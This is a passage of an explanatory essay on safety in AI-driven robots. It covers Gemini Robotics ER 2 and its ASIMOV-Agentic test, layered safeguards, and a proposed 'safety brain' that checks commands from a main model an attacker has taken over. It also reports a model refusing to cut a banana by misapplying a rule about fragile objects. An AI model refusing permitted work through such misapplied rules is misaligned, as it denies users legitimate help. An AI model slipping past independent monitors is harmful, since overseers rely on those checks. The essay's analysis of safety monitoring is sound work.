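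The release introduced a test, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. For example, the planner should refuse to lift a pot that is too heavy for the arm, and ask which of two cups holds the hot tea if it can't tell. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) adds that the test covers enforcing safety constraints and monitoring the surroundings.

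This is closer to a robot's real work than labelling sentences good or bad. It also gives credit for asking a question, which SafeGate, the check on household commands, did too rarely. The two announcements give no ASIMOV-Agentic scores, and the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), refers readers to a separate safety report for those evaluations.

The company reports results on two other safety tests, one for following safety instructions and one for detecting people nearby. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 outperformed its April 2026 predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models on both. They also found that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. They don't explain what halting involves for a robot that has to keep its balance.

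Timing is still difficult for ER 2. In a test of finding the exact video frame where an event occurs, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, its average error was 0.96 seconds. At a pouring rate of 40 ml a second, stopping that late would spill about 40 ml.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of tests for such robots, reports that ASIMOV-Agentic covers decisions about payload, reach, uncertainty and whether to stop or continue. It also finds that no test measures the full delay on a real robot, from the danger appearing to the motors responding, so a planner could score perfectly on its decisions and still stop the robot too late.

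In November 2026, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a newer movement model that is meant to improve dexterity, reliability and safety.

### Rules among other safeguards

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards, so that safety doesn't depend on the model's judgement alone. Semantic safeguards deal with unsafe decisions, physical ones would include limits on force and speed, and operational ones presumably cover who may use the robot and where.

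The company compares its stack of safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese, as Serve's chief executive did after a Serve robot drove into a bus shelter. The comparison works only if the holes are in different places, so layers that share a camera give less protection than the same number of independent layers.

Google DeepMind notes that the model's stopping when someone enters the robot's working area "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for ER 2 also forbids users to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury. Taken literally, this ban would rule out using the models to carry hot soup through a restaurant full of children. A restaurant that used the model for planning would still need a separate, certified protective stop.

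### The safety brain

In the 2025 paper, Sermanet and colleagues sketched a more independent safeguard called a "safety brain", a guarded and physically separate module between the robot's main model and its motors. The module would hold the constitution and check every instruction against it, including commands from a remote operator. That check could have mattered when an operator drove Coco's robot into a bus shelter.

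They didn't build this module, but they did test one part of it, a second model that checks commands from a main model that an attacker has taken over. The test used seven dangerous driving commands, such as hitting a pedestrian or driving off a bridge. The second model caught all seven with some constitutions. It also caught all seven without a constitution when its prompt asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real.

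The checker caught all seven dangerous commands, but a sample this small is compatible with a miss rate of up to 35%. The test included no safe commands, so a checker that blocked everything would also have scored 100%. The experiment supports using a second check, but it provides little evidence that the constitution made the check work.

Google DeepMind's later systems do much of the safety checking in the planner. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a multi-layered safety mechanism that reasons explicitly about violations. In Gemini Robotics 2, ER 2 plans the task and must also refuse unsafe tool calls. This is convenient because the planner already has the context, but if it mistakes a cup of hot tea for an empty one, it will probably miss the error when it checks its own plan.

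The closest match to the safety brain may be *LEASH* (November 2026), a safety layer that fits around nearly any model-driven robot. The paper reports that it reduces risk both in simulation (92 tasks) and on physical robots (13 tasks). LEASH fills the safety brain's role of checking another model's commands, but the 2025 proposal also required physical separation and trustworthy camera signals, and a program running on the robot's main computer would provide neither. SafeGate and the household guard models also check a planner's work from outside it, but they too are research software.

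### Readable rules and undetected facts

A nurse or a factory manager can read, change or delete a rule in a short written constitution, but nobody can find and delete one habit in a trained network with billions of adjustable numbers. For example, one generated rule is to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. A healthcare facility might want to keep that rule, but it would make a robot useless in most homes, so anyone using the robot at home could delete it.

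A written rule also makes a refusal easier to check. In a live video test by Sermanet and colleagues, the model approved using a knife on a banana but not on a hand, citing the rule against harming living things. In another attempt, it recognised the banana but refused to cut it, absurdly applying a rule that protects fragile objects. Because the model named the rule, a person could see which rule to amend.

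This advantage shrinks as the constitution grows. Few restaurant managers would read 50,000 words of rules or notice that two of them conflict. For most users, a 32-rule constitution drawn from science fiction is probably a better choice than the top-scoring constitution. It averaged 82.3%, only 2 points lower, and its 12,545 characters make it a twenty-fourth of the length.

A readable rule does nothing if the robot doesn't detect that it applies. After the soup accident in Pocheon, a restaurant might write, "Do not carry uncovered hot food past a child." The robot has to detect that the soup is hot, that the bowl has no lid, that the person ahead is a child, and that its route passes within the child's reach. If it gets each of these right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it applies the rule correctly in 81% of such cases, however the rule is worded.

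Rules differ greatly in how much they ask the robot to detect. The first three below paraphrase rules from the generated constitutions:

| Rule | What the robot must detect | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not swing the arm fast near a person | A person, a distance and the arm's speed | Motion filter |
| Hand objects to people safely | Which part is sharp or hot, and where the hand is | Guard model, then motion filter |
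| Put people's safety and well-being first | Anything that might hurt someone | None until someone makes it more specific |
| Do not carry uncovered hot food past a child | Heat, a lid, a child and the route | Tray sensor, guard model and route planner |

The first rule is the least ambitious and the easiest to enforce. The third would probably win the most agreement, but it contains nothing an engineer can measure. A useful constitution would therefore list the facts that trigger each rule and the sensor that supplies each fact.

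The rule should also specify what the robot does when it lacks a fact. Steam is a poor guide to the temperature of soup, since a layer of fat can hold the steam in. If the robot can't tell whether a bowl is hot, the rule could require it to treat the bowl as hot, drive slowly and keep well away from children. The robot would then stop or detour unnecessarily for some bowls of cold noodles, but a temperature sensor in the tray could prevent most of these errors.
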